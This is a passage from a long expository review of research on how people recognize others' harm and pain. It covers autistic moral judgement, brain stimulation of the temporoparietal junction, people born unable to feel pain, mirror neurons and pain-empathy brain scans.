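A child might pass Blair's test just by noticing that someone is upset, but people can get upset without being victims. In 2006 Leslie and two colleagues told autistic children a story in which one child eats his own biscuit and another child cries because he wanted both biscuits. The children distinguished this "cry baby" from a real victim. To do so they had to consider whose biscuit it was, much as an observer has to know who owns the golf clubs before deciding whether Alice has harmed Bob.

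Margoni and Surian nevertheless think that autistic children rely heavily on what they can see. They cite a study in which autistic schoolchildren, unlike other children, judged a wrong more harshly if the victim cried. In another study, autistic people did not rate moral wrongs as more serious than merely disgusting acts, such as drinking tomato soup out of the bowl at a dinner party. The second result counts more against the claim that autistic people recognize harm as others do, since paying attention to tears seems reasonable. A victim who cries has probably been hurt more than one who doesn't.

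### What someone meant and what happened

In most of these stories, someone means to do something bad and succeeds. To separate intention from result, psychologists write four versions of the same story. In an example from *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* (Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues, 2016), Steve and Nathan are restocking shelves in a storeroom. Nathan is working just below Steve when Steve puts a box on the top shelf.

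| | The shelf holds and Nathan is fine | The shelf breaks and Nathan is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| **Steve thinks it will hold** | Neutral act | Accidental harm |
| **Steve thinks it will break** | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

Nathan is equally hurt in both versions on the right. An observer needs to know what Steve believed to judge Steve, but not to recognize that Nathan was harmed.

Moran and colleagues asked 13 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults to rate how morally permissible each action was in stories of this kind, where the bad outcome was someone's death. The autistic group judged accidental harm less permissible than the non-autistic group did (t = 2.87, p < 0.009). The two groups did not differ reliably on neutral acts, attempted harm or intentional harm. The non-autistic group judged attempted harm clearly worse than accidental harm, while the autistic group did not reliably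 distinguish the two.

With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about one standard deviation. It is therefore decent evidence that the groups differ over accidents, but much weaker evidence that they agree about everything else.

Moran and colleagues conclude that autistic people give too little weight to innocent intentions and, as a result, too much to bad outcomes. They compare this with how young children reason. Four-year-olds say that someone who sends a lost traveller the wrong way while trying to help is naughtier than someone who tries to mislead him and fails. However, the autistic adults condemned attempted murder about as strongly as everyone else did, even though nobody was hurt. People who judged mainly by outcomes would have been more lenient. Autistic people seem to take intentions into account but to excuse less harm when the intention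 was good.

It is also unclear whether the autistic adults were making a mistake. Moran and colleagues say that these questions have no truly correct answers and that non-autistic people disagree about them too. One of their examples is whether it is reasonable to assume that a white powder in an unfamiliar chemical factory is sugar. Someone could understand that the person believed it was sugar and still think she should have checked.

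### Did they notice the victim?

Ratings of blame or permissibility show only indirectly whether a person has noticed the harm. Buon, Dupoux and colleagues (2013) tested this more directly in *The Role of Causal and Intentional Judgments in Moral Reasoning*. They showed autistic and non-autistic adults wordless cartoons in which one character attacked another, hurt him by accident, or was merely present when he was hurt. The two groups did not differ in judging how much the victim suffered or who had caused it, but they differed slightly in judging what the other character had intended and how much blame he deserved.

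This is the clearest evidence that autistic people notice the victim's harm and differ mainly in how they judge the person who caused it. It fits Moran's results, and the cartoons are useful because participants could follow them without advanced grammar. But the groups were small, and physical injuries are the easiest harms to recognize because, like the broken arm, they don't depend on what the victim believes or wants.

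The written stories make harm even easier to recognize because they state the outcome, such as that Nathan is hurt. A harder test would describe a gift or a secretly read diary and leave the participant to decide whether anyone is worse off.

Studies of faux pas come closer to this. A faux pas is a remark that unintentionally hurts or embarrasses someone, as when a guest insults the curtains without knowing that the host has just made them. To see the harm, an observer usually has to consider what the host knows and feels. Moran and colleagues report that autistic adults correctly judge whether a story contains a faux pas, but often give unusual or inaccurate reasons for their answers. They may reason differently from other people, or they may reason the same way but have trouble explaining it. Autistic adults also make more errors than others when judging a person's state of mind from a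 photograph of the eyes, so some may be more likely to miss distress that shows only in someone's expression.

Studies disagree even about whether autistic people judge accidental harm more harshly than others do. In one study that Margoni and Surian describe, autistic children aged 4 to 14 did not distinguish deliberate wrongs, such as cancelling a meeting without telling anyone, from accidental ones, such as missing it because the bus broke down. In another, autistic children judged deliberate harm more harshly than accidental harm, but did not mention intentions when explaining why. *Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism*, a review, describes a study in which autistic adults judged people more strictly than non-autistic adults did, both for deliberately giving away someone's embarrassing secret and for letting it slip. If that result is typical, autistic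 people may be somewhat stricter in general, not just about accidents.

### A brain region that responds to intentions

The right temporoparietal junction, a patch of the brain's surface above and behind the right ear, becomes more active when people think about what others believe. In *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013) tested whether this region distinguishes deliberate harm from accidents. Participants read stories while in a brain scanner. In one story, the participant served peanuts to a cousin with an allergy, either knowing about the allergy or not.

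The scanner estimates activity in thousands of small cubes of the brain, giving a pattern for each story. If a region encodes the difference between deliberate and accidental harm, the patterns for two accidents should be more alike than the patterns for an accident and a deliberate harm. Koster-Hale and colleagues found this in the right temporoparietal junction of non-autistic adults, and found it again in two more experiments with different stories. People whose patterns for deliberate and accidental harm were more distinct also differentiated more between the two in their judgements (r = 0.6).

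In 16 autistic adults, the patterns in this region distinguished harmful acts from neutral ones as clearly as in the non-autistic group, but did not distinguish accidental harms from deliberate ones. This matches the behavioural studies, in which both groups registered the harm but differed in how they registered the intention.

The ratings complicate this picture. Koster-Hale and colleagues standardized each person's ratings of blame, so that zero is that person's own average.

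| Type of act | Non-autistic adults | Autistic adults |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional harm | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Accidental harm | −0.38 | −0.23 |
| Neutral act | −0.8 | −0.77 |

The autistic adults blamed people a little more for accidents than the non-autistic adults did, but they still blamed deliberate harm far more than accidents. Their brains must therefore have encoded the difference somewhere, even though it did not show up in the scans. They may rely on other regions, or the same region may encode intentions in a way that the method can't detect. Either way, the two groups gave much the same verdicts with measurably different brain activity. The region doesn't seem to work differently in every task, since a larger study by Nicholas Dufour and colleagues found similar brain activation in autistic and non-autistic adults during false-belief tasks.

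Scans show only that activity in a region goes along with a judgement. To test whether the region contributes to the judgement, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) disrupted its activity in non-autistic volunteers in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*. They held a magnetic coil against the scalp to induce weak currents that briefly disrupt the brain cells underneath. In one experiment, the volunteers received 25 minutes of stimulation before reading the stories. In the other, they received half-second bursts at the moment of judging.

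In one story, a man lets his girlfriend walk across a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she crosses unharmed. Volunteers judged such attempts to harm more permissible after stimulation of the right temporoparietal junction than after stimulation of a nearby region. Their judgements shifted modestly towards the outcome. Saxe told MIT News, in *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets*, that stimulation "doesn't completely reverse people's moral judgments, it just biases them".

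The effects of brain stimulation on non-autistic people don't match the way autistic people judge harm. The volunteers became more lenient about failed attempts, whereas Moran's autistic and non-autistic groups judged failed attempts alike. Young told Live Science, in *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*, that the volunteers also judged accidents more harshly, but Leloup and colleagues list that effect as not significant. The two experiments had only 8 and 12 participants.

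Later studies, which passed a weak direct current through the scalp, produced conflicting results about what the region does. Some found effects mainly on judgments of attempted harms, and others mainly on judgments of accidents. In Leloup and colleagues' experiments, a low current meant to make the region less excitable led people to judge accidents slightly more severely, though the effect was only marginally significant. A stronger current of the same type led them to judge accidents less severely. The region probably influences how people use intentions in their judgments. Nobody has shown that it is necessary for noticing that a victim is hurt, and these experiments were not designed to test that.

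### Feeling for the victim

If autistic people judge accidents more harshly, it may be because the victim's suffering affects them strongly. *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures* (Fittipaldi, Armony and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 autistic and 27 non-autistic adults. Everyone read 24 stories in which a man hurts someone or damages their property, and chose a punishment from 1 to 9. About half of each group read graphic descriptions of the harm, and the rest read plain descriptions of the same harm.

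Autistic people punished accidents more severely when the description was graphic. They also punished graphically described accidents more severely than non-autistic people did. The two groups did not differ when the wording was plain. Graphic wording also affected non-autistic people, but only when John had acted deliberately.

On this evidence, autistic people are not indifferent to victims. Fittipaldi and colleagues suggest that when a story is upsetting and the harmer's intention is innocent, autistic people rely more on their emotional response. But the groups did not differ when the wording was plain, which casts doubt on the earlier finding about accidents unless the earlier stories were unusually upsetting. The lack of a difference may also be due to chance, since only 13 to 15 people from each group read each type of wording. Fittipaldi and colleagues also matched the groups on general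 mental abilities such as planning and self-control, which could explain why their results differ from those of earlier studies, which had not done this.

They did not measure alexithymia, difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. In *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016) put its frequency at 40–65% among autistic people and about 10% among others. According to the alexithymia hypothesis, it accounts for the emotional differences that researchers have attributed to autism. Some evidence supports this. When researchers control for alexithymia, autistic people's brain activity while they empathize with someone in pain no longer looks unusual.

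Patil and colleagues gave 17 autistic and 17 non-autistic adults dilemmas such as whether to push one person to his death to save several others. The groups gave similar answers on average. Within the autistic group, people with stronger autistic traits were less willing to sacrifice the victim, apparently because the situation distressed them more. People with stronger alexithymic traits were more willing, apparently because they felt less concern for him, and the two tendencies roughly cancelled out. The sample is too small to establish this pattern firmly, but if it holds, studies of autism might disagree because some include more people with alexithymia than others.

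Alexithymia also bears on simulation theory, perhaps more directly than autism does. In Goldman's account, an observer has to recognize the feeling that her simulation produces before she can attribute it to someone else. A person who can't tell her own frustration from anger should have trouble with this step. Gordon's version doesn't predict this trouble, because it doesn't require her to look inward. The moral dilemmas don't test this prediction, because participants judge what one should do rather than what the victim feels.

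The largest study of autistic people's moral views deals more with caring about harm than with recognizing it. In *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*, Greenberg, Holt and colleagues (2024) gave a questionnaire to 307 autistic and 415 other adults. Participants rated, for example, how much someone's emotional suffering matters when they decide whether an act is wrong. The two groups scored the same on Care, which measures concern for the vulnerable and dislike of harm. Among autistic people, Care scores rose with affective empathy but not with scores for working out what others think and feel. The scores are self-reported, and someone can care a great deal about suffering yet often fail to notice it. The result does, however, distinguish autism from psychopathy, in which people may understand others well but care little about them.

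Greenberg and colleagues also found that autistic people were more likely to endorse fairness over care. They suggest that people can make moral judgements either through empathy or by analysing situations in terms of rules. This resembles the idea that autistic adults use learned rules to reach the usual verdicts about harm. That idea is plausible, but the evidence that autistic people reason more deliberately is inconsistent. In *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, Bastan, Beck and Surtees (2024) compared 24 autistic adults with 24 non-autistic adults of similar age, gender and ability. The autistic group described themselves as less intuitive, but neither their performance on reasoning problems nor their judgements of characters in short stories showed a meaningful difference in deliberation.

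### Why the theoretical dispute continues

Both theories can explain why someone might judge accidents harshly. A simulation theorist can say that a reader who knows the shelf broke has to set this knowledge aside to imagine Steve's position, which some people find harder than others. A theory-theorist can say that the reader has to apply the concept of a false belief, which some people do less readily when they also have a serious injury to think about.

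The attempted-harm story is a problem for both explanations because Steve has a false belief there too. He thinks the shelf will break, and it holds. If autistic adults had trouble working out false beliefs, by either method, they should also have judged these attempts differently than non-autistic adults did. Moran's study detected no such difference. The difference over accidents may therefore have less to do with working out what Steve believes than with deciding how far his innocence excuses him, which neither theory covers.

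Evidence from the false-belief task has the same weakness. A child can fail the task because she doesn't understand beliefs or can't imagine Sally's position, but also because she has trouble understanding the wording or holding back the answer she knows to be true. Those last two skills are useful for many tasks that have nothing to do with minds. The "broken mirror" account, which attributes autism to differences in the brain's mirroring systems, would not settle the matter either, since a person might fail to mirror others and still simulate them in imagination.

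Autistic people also differ greatly from one another. Moran's autistic participants had an average IQ of 120 and passed the false-belief test, so we can learn little from them about the children who failed it in 1985. If autistic participants reason about minds in different ways, the group's average may not describe any of them.

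## How people born unable to feel pain judge the pain of others

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt physical pain, but they have most other human senses and feelings. This makes their judgments easier to interpret than those of autistic people, who differ from others in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference explains an unusual judgment. If people recognize what hurts others by drawing on their own pain, those who have never felt any should be bad at it. The condition is therefore the most direct human test of whether someone must have felt a harm to recognize it.

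### Growing up without pain

One form of the condition comes from faults in SCN9A, a gene that nerve cells that detect injury need to build a channel for signaling to the spinal cord and brain. MedlinePlus' *Channelopathy-associated congenital insensitivity to pain* explains that people without a working channel can tell hot from cold and sharp from dull, but cannot sense that a drink is burning their tongue. Many also cannot smell. Other forms have other causes, and *Genetic landscape of congenital insensitivity to pain* (2023) counts more than 20 genes linked to these and related nerve disorders. All are so rare that most of what doctors know comes from single patients and small groups.

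Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, identified the gene by studying six children from three families in northern Pakistan. They first heard of a ten-year-old boy there who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died at about 14, after jumping off a roof, before they could examine him. All six children they examined had injured their lips or tongues by biting them when small, and two had lost the tip of the tongue. Most had also had broken bones or bone infections, which were noticed only because the child was limping or had stopped using a limb.

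None of the six knew what pain felt like, but the older ones knew which actions ought to cause it, and they acted hurt after football tackles. They must have learned this from other people, because they could not have learned it by feeling pain themselves.

People with such conditions often discover their own injuries from outward signs, as an onlooker would. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) quotes a medical report on a woman who often smelled her flesh burning before she noticed she was hurt. If they rely on such signs for themselves, they might be fairly good at reading them in others.

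### Rating other people's injuries

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared how people born unable to feel pain and people who feel pain normally judge the pain of others. According to The Neurocritic's blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the experiment included 12 patients and a large control group. The patients had felt no pain anywhere in the body since birth, and they did not grimace or pull away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them, pressed hard on them, or touched them with something at 0 or 50 °C.

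Participants judged other people's pain from short written descriptions, facial expressions and video clips. The descriptions covered painful events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite. The clips came from a website of amateur accident videos and showed, for example, a skateboarder falling on his back or a woman falling forward on a treadmill. They did not show the victims' faces and contained no visible or audible signs of pain. Participants rated the pain in each description and clip from 1 to 10.

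| Evidence of pain | Patients compared with controls |
|---|---|
| A description of the event | No difference in ratings |
| A facial expression | Very similar tendency to infer pain |
| A film of the event, with no visible or audible sign of pain | Lower and more variable ratings, with a weaker unpleasant reaction to watching |

The patients did well on the descriptions and the faces, so a person can recognize much of other people's pain without ever having felt any. To judge pain, the patients could mostly rely on knowing what hurts people and on the signs people give when they are hurt. When those signs were missing, the patients tended to underestimate the pain.

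The descriptions were probably the easiest test for the patients. From hearing other people talk, they could already know that dental drilling without a painkiller is awful and that a mosquito bite is a nuisance. But people don't have a standard opinion about how much it hurts to come off a treadmill at a particular speed and land on one's hands, so a patient has to estimate it from the fall itself. Viewers who have felt the pain of a fall can also use their memory of it, or their own wince as they watch.

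Odd use of the rating scale is unlikely, on its own, to explain why the patients gave the films lower ratings. Someone who has never been in pain doesn't know what an 8 feels like, so her numbers might mean little. But the patients' ratings matched everyone else's when they rated descriptions on a scale of the same length.

It is harder to know whether their ratings of the films were mistaken, because Danziger and colleagues compared them with those of a control group that was also guessing how the skateboarder felt. The lower ratings may have been further from the truth, since people who feel pain normally already tend to underestimate it in others. Pediadol (2013), a French source on the treatment of pain, describes this as a general tendency and reports that a patient's sex, age, ethnic origin and even looks can affect a doctor's estimate and choice of painkiller. Dirupo, Totaro and colleagues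 likewise say that healthcare providers often underestimate patients' pain (*Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*). People who have felt pain evidently can still fail to recognize it in others, and the people in the study who had never felt it seem to have made the same error to a greater degree.

The error would matter most when someone is injured but doesn't wince, like the stoical cyclist. If the cyclist cried out, an observer who has never felt pain would probably judge the cyclist's pain as accurately as anyone else.

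### What the ratings mean for simulation and theory

The patients gave tooth drilling the usual pain rating. A patient who judged it by imagining her own tooth being drilled would have rated it low, because she would feel nothing unpleasant except perhaps the noise. The patients must therefore have used knowledge about other people, as theory-theorists would expect. If people could judge pain only by simulating it, the patients should have failed all three tests. Heal's version of simulation theory also fits the results, since she applies it only to reasoning.

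The films are better evidence for simulation. Both groups saw the same falls, and the patients seem to have known as much as the controls about what hurts people in general, yet the patients rated the pain lower. The most likely reason is that the controls' own experience of pain helped them. They may have re-created a faint version of the pain, or they may have learned from years of falling over which falls hurt most. But the second explanation is consistent with theory-theory.

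Like the patients, everyone encounters pains in others that they have never felt themselves. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher, asked in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can empathize with a dog that has hurt its tail. These cases are easier because the man can extrapolate from other pains he has had, while the patients had to extrapolate from feelings that were not physical pain.

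### Why empathy mattered more for the patients

Some patients rated the pain in the films much lower than others did. Danziger and colleagues had also given everyone a questionnaire about affective empathy, on which patients and controls had similar scores. Patients with higher scores inferred more pain from both faces and the filmed accidents, but the controls' scores had no such relationship with their judgements of pain.

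Danziger and colleagues conclude that people who cannot feel pain may greatly underestimate it in others, especially without emotional cues, unless they are empathic enough to compensate. They may have to make an effort to imagine the pain of a fall, which other people may recognize without special empathy. If so, the patients' ability to recognize pain depends more on how much they care about people than everyone else's does.

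The correlation could have another explanation. Empathic patients may have paid more attention to injured people over the years and so learned more about which injuries hurt. That knowledge would help them judge the pain in the films, and their empathy while watching might add nothing. The correlation is also uncertain because there were only 12 patients. In a group that small, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and small studies that find a significant correlation tend to exaggerate its strength.

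### The same brain response without the pain

In 2009 Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned the brains of 13 people with the condition and 13 controls as they watched videos of injuries to body parts and of faces in pain (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*). The team focused mainly on two regions: the anterior insula, in a deep fold at the side of the brain, and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, on the inner surface between its two halves. Both become active when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. Many researchers had taken this as a sign that observers re-create the pain they see.

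Both regions responded much the same in patients and controls. Danziger told Science News that his team had expected a huge difference. Since the patients had no pain to re-create, he and his colleagues concluded that the activity probably reflects how upsetting it is to see someone in pain. The same regions respond to grief and social exclusion, which the patients can feel. The result does not rule out mirroring of pain elsewhere in the brain. Danziger thought it might occur in the amygdala, which is important for emotion, but nearby bone interfered with the scanner's signal there.

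The groups did differ in two ways. In the controls but not the patients, stronger activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex went along with greater bodily arousal. Only the patients' empathy scores rose with activity in regions along the brain's midline that help people take another person's perspective. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, identifies these regions as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead, and, when the patients looked at faces, a rear part of the cingulate cortex.

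Danziger and colleagues suggest that the patients compensate by taking the other person's emotional perspective, perhaps by relating the injury to emotional pain of their own. Danziger described this process as "far from automatic". Such compensation would explain why empathy mattered more to the patients' ratings in 2006. The scans make this theory more plausible but don't come close to proving it. The midline regions are active in many kinds of thinking, so activity there is weak evidence that someone is taking another's perspective. A correlation that is significant in one group of 13 and not in another may also differ between the groups only by chance.

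The brain scans are also a little hard to reconcile with the ratings. In 2006 the patients reacted to the filmed accidents with less distress than the controls, but in 2009 the regions that supposedly register distress were about equally active in both groups. The two studies used different videos, and the later ones included faces, which may explain the discrepancy. Or these regions may respond to anything that grabs a person's attention.

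*The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals* (Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues, 2016) provides some evidence for this. The researchers pressed a fine point into the hands of two people with SCN9A mutations and four controls. Both groups rated the sensation about equally intense (4.6 and 4.4 out of 10), but only the controls found it painful. The regions that normally respond to pain, including the insula, were active in everyone, with no significant difference between the groups. Six people are far too few to establish that the responses were the same. In Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, the neuroscientist Tor Wager also objected that the researchers should have increased the stimulus and compared how activity changed in each group. Still, activity in these regions is poor evidence that a person feels pain, whether the injury is their own or someone else's.

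### How much the patients can tell us

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2006 rating tests on a new group of patients. Later research has focused on the genetics of the condition and on what the patients can feel. Some of it suggests that their condition affects more than pain. *Nav1.7 is required for normal C-low threshold mechanoreceptor function* (2022) compared six patients with 86 controls and found that the patients also process the emotional side of touch abnormally. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017) raised the possibility that the patients' brains may also have developed differently. Their own study, *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, tested ordinary volunteers whose pain was dulled by hypnosis.

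The patients can't settle whether a mind with no feelings could do as well, because they still have feelings other than pain. They have been frightened, lonely and embarrassed, so they know what it is like for something to feel bad, and for one thing to feel worse than another. They have probably also had far more instruction about injury than most people, because their parents and doctors have to teach them what everyone else learns from pain. An AI could get plenty of this instruction from text. But if the patients draw on their own grief or fear to understand pain, an AI without feelings would have to understand it some other way.

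The tests also measured judgements of pain, which is only one part of harm. A patient who has walked on a broken leg without noticing knows better than most people that an injury can be serious without hurting. She may see that the skateboarder has injured his back and still rate his pain as a 4 when other viewers would rate it a 7. That lower rating would not stop her from calling an ambulance, but if she were his nurse, it could lead her to give him too little morphine.

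## Mirror neurons and the brain's response to other people's pain

The scans of people born unable to feel pain called into question the belief that observers re-create the pain they see. That belief owed a lot to earlier experiments on monkeys, which studied hand movements rather than pain.

### Neurons that respond to doing and seeing

In the early 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti's laboratory in Parma used electrodes to record single neurons in area F5 of macaques, a brain region that helps plan hand and mouth movements. Many of these neurons respond more to what a movement achieves than to the movement itself, so the researchers gave them names such as "grasping", "holding" and "tearing" neurons.

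Some of these neurons also fired when the monkey sat still and watched an experimenter do the same thing. In 1996 the laboratory described 92 of them, out of 532 neurons recorded in two monkeys, and called them mirror neurons. They generally did not respond to food on its own or to a hand miming a grasp. Fewer than a third responded to the same action done in the same way, whether the monkey performed it or saw it. Most of the others matched loosely. For example, a neuron might fire when the monkey picked up food between finger and thumb, and also when it saw any kind of grasp.

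Vittorio Gallese, who had worked on these experiments, and the simulation theorist Alvin Goldman argued in their 1998 paper *Mirror neurons and the simulation theory of mind-reading* that mirror neurons supported simulation theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits them with first making this connection. Roughly, they argued that when a monkey sees a man reach for a raisin, its mirror neurons produce activity like that of planning its own grasp. Something stops the plan from becoming a movement, much as a simulation theorist's pretend decision stays "off-line". An observer capable of mindreading could then attribute the plan's goal to the man. This process works back from behaviour to the goal behind it, whereas the student who thought about Mr Tees started with his situation and arrived at his frustration.

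Theory-theory gives no obvious reason why an observer's movement-planning neurons should become active, since she could apply general knowledge about actions without planning one. Gallese and Goldman suggested that mirror neurons might be a forerunner of the human ability to read minds, but they did not claim that macaques read minds as people do.

The argument assumes that mirroring comes before the observer understands the action. The psychologist Gergely Csibra questioned this in an online essay, *Mirror neurons and action observation. Is simulation involved?* He proposed that the observer first works out the goal by other means, and that her motor system then works out how she would reach it, which helps her predict what will happen next. Most mirror neurons match actions only loosely, which fits his proposal well, because a neuron that responds to any sort of grasp can't be copying the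 movement in detail.

The philosopher Shannon Spaulding raised a different objection in 2012. Even if mirror neurons help with mindreading, they may do so by supplying information about what someone is doing, which the observer then interprets using a theory. The monkey recordings can't rule this out, since they show which neurons fire but not how the animal uses their activity.

### Felt and observed pain

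Singer and colleagues (2004), in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*, looked for something similar in human pain. According to innovations-report's *Feeling empathy for a loved-one*, they recruited 16 couples, assuming that partners would feel empathy for each other, and scanned each woman with her partner beside the scanner. Electrodes on their hands delivered shocks. The woman could not see her partner's face, but a coloured signal showed her who was about to receive a shock and whether it would be painful or mild.

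The anterior insula, part of the anterior cingulate cortex, and parts of the brainstem and cerebellum became active both when the woman was hurt and when the signal meant that the man was. The insula and cingulate responded more strongly in women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires. But only the woman's own pain activated the regions that register where a pain is and what it feels like, including the somatosensory cortex, which maps the surface of the body. Singer and colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not the sensation.

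This striking result reveals little about how people recognize harm. The woman learned from a coloured signal that her partner was in pain, so she didn't need the insula activity that followed to find out.

Later experiments often used pictures or films of injuries, from which viewers had to judge the pain for themselves. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* (Riečanský and Lamm, 2019) reviews many of these experiments and reports that the somatosensory cortex does respond to the sight of an injured body. The motor system responds too. For example, when people watch a needle enter a muscle in someone's hand, their brains send weaker signals to the same muscle in their own hand.

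Riečanský and Lamm think these responses are best understood as part of a system for defending the body. One such response, a stronger reflex to pull a limb away from pain, also occurs when people look at unpleasant pictures in which nobody is in pain. A viewer who sees a knife slip may therefore be preparing to protect her own fingers. This is not the same as feeling the other person's pain, though it could still help her notice that he is hurt.

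### What overlapping activity can hide

Each small cube in a brain scan contains many thousands of neurons, and the scanner measures only their combined effect on blood flow. Suppose 5,000 of the neurons in a cube respond to a person's own pain and a different 5,000 respond to the sight of someone else's. The cube will look equally active in both cases, even though no neuron has responded to both. Gallese's laboratory could rule out this kind of overlap between separate groups of neurons in monkeys because it recorded one neuron at a time, which researchers can rarely do in people.

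In 2008, Ilan Dinstein and colleagues made this criticism of brain research on human actions. They scanned people playing rock-paper-scissors and trained a computer program to tell from the activity in one brain region which move a player was making. The program could also learn to tell which move a player was watching. But a program trained on the moves players made could not identify the moves they saw, even though the region was active in both cases.

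Even neurons that respond to both one's own pain and another person's might be responding to something other than pain, as the scans of people who can't feel pain suggested. The insula and cingulate cortex are among the regions that researchers most often find active in experiments of any kind. A partner's injury is important to the person observing it, and the shared activity may reflect that importance.

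Researchers on both sides of this dispute, including Singer and two prominent defenders of mirroring, Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola, wrote *The Anatomy of Suffering* together (Zaki, Wager and colleagues, 2016). They argue that asking whether empathic pain is real pain is unhelpful. Hitting your hand with a hammer involves a location, an intensity, a crushing quality, unpleasantness, a rush of arousal, a shift of attention and an urge to rub the hand. Seeing a friend do it may involve only some of these. They recommend testing each brain response against a range of events, such as mild touch, disgusting pictures and losing money, to find out which components it tracks.

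### Separate patterns

Pattern analysis gets round part of the problem by using the differences between neighbouring cubes, which an ordinary analysis averages away. A computer program learns a weight for each cube from the scans of people who rated how much something hurt. To score a new scan, researchers multiply the activity in each cube by its weight and add up the results:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

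*x* is the activity in cube *i* and *w* is the cube's weight. Suppose a region has only two cubes, with weights 2 and −1. When a person's own pain gets worse, activity rises by 2 units in the first cube and 1 in the second. When the pain she is watching gets worse, it rises by 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The region's average rises by 1.5 in both cases, so an ordinary analysis shows complete overlap. But the score rises by 3 for her own pain and doesn't change for the other person's.

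*Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar result across the whole brain. The researchers applied heat of 46 to 48 °C to the forearms and feet of 28 volunteers, and showed them photographs of injured hands and feet. The volunteers imagined that the injuries in the photographs were happening to them. The researchers scored the brain scans with a pattern developed in earlier work for felt pain, and trained a new pattern for observed pain. They then measured how often each pattern could distinguish a volunteer's response to the most intense pain from the response to the least intense.

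| | Felt pain | Observed pain |
|---|---|---|
| **Pattern for felt pain** | 28 of 28 people | 9 of 28 people |
| **Pattern for observed pain** | 18 of 28 people | 28 of 28 people |

Guessing would give about 14, and neither 9 nor 18 is reliably different from that. Each pattern tracked one kind of pain perfectly but did no better than chance on the other. Even within the insula and cingulate cortex, where both kinds of pain activated the same areas, the two patterns had dissimilar weights.

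The pattern for observed pain relied mostly on regions that people use to think about other minds, including the temporoparietal junction. The scans also showed whether a volunteer was looking at an injured hand or foot, but this information was not in the regions that map a person's own body. Krishnan and colleagues infer that the shared activity in earlier studies did not come from shared pain.

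That would count against mirroring, though less so against simulation theory. The volunteers were imagining themselves in someone else's position, which is what Goldman's high-level simulation involves. They seem to have done this without reactivating the pattern for felt pain.

Braboszcz and colleagues suspect that the instructions explain the result, because people told to imagine an injury will use the brain regions involved in imagining. Their own experiment gave no such instructions, and a similar analysis found shared patterns in the insula, although in only 11 people. Krishnan and colleagues, however, thought that their instructions made overlap more likely. They also tested their patterns on 15 people who had simply watched, and could still separate felt from observed pain, though less cleanly.

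Zaki and colleagues make the more serious point that a program trained on levels of heat picks out whatever tracks heat best, so it may miss unpleasantness common to both kinds of pain. Krishnan and colleagues accept that a program trained on both kinds at once would be better at finding what the two share.

Two later studies did find more in common between feeling pain and seeing others in pain. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, trained one brain-activity pattern on pictures of injuries and another on pictures of faces in pain. The two patterns were similar, and both predicted how much pain people felt from heat. They responded little to other upsetting pictures.

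Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, thought that how sharply the brain separates its own pain from another person's might depend on the person. Up to a quarter of people report feeling pain when they see someone hurt. The researchers compared 40 such people with 25 others while shocks supposedly went to either the participant or the experimenter. A program that used activity in the brain's pain regions to identify whose pain a trial involved was less accurate for people who reported feeling others' pain. In one sensory region, a program trained on responses to the experimenter's pain was also better at detecting the participant's own pain in this group than in the others.

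Those findings are uneven. The same program could not reliably detect the experimenter's pain, even though it had learned from that pain, so it is unclear what it was detecting. The ratings are more relevant to harm recognition. People who reported feeling others' pain rated the experimenter's pain higher than other participants did. But the experimenter was acting and received no shocks, so the higher ratings were not more accurate.

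### Dulling the observer's own pain

If people use their own pain system to judge pain in others, then dulling that system should make other people's pain seem milder. Testing this prediction can give stronger evidence than a brain scan alone, because researchers can change the pain system and see whether people's judgments change too.

Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, gave 49 people a placebo that they believed was a strong painkiller, and compared them with 53 people who did not get it. Everyone then received shocks and saw another person receive them. The researchers had told the placebo group that the treatment did nothing for the other person. The placebo group rated their own pain 0.79 standard deviations lower than the comparison group did. They also rated the other person's pain 0.52 standard deviations lower, and the unpleasantness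 of watching it 0.44 lower. Activity in their insula and cingulate cortex was lower too, both for their own pain and for the other person's.

Placebos relieve pain partly by releasing the body's own opioids. In a second experiment, Rütgen and colleagues gave the placebo to 50 more people, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids. Those who took naltrexone rated both their own pain and the other person's higher than the rest did, as if they had never had the placebo.

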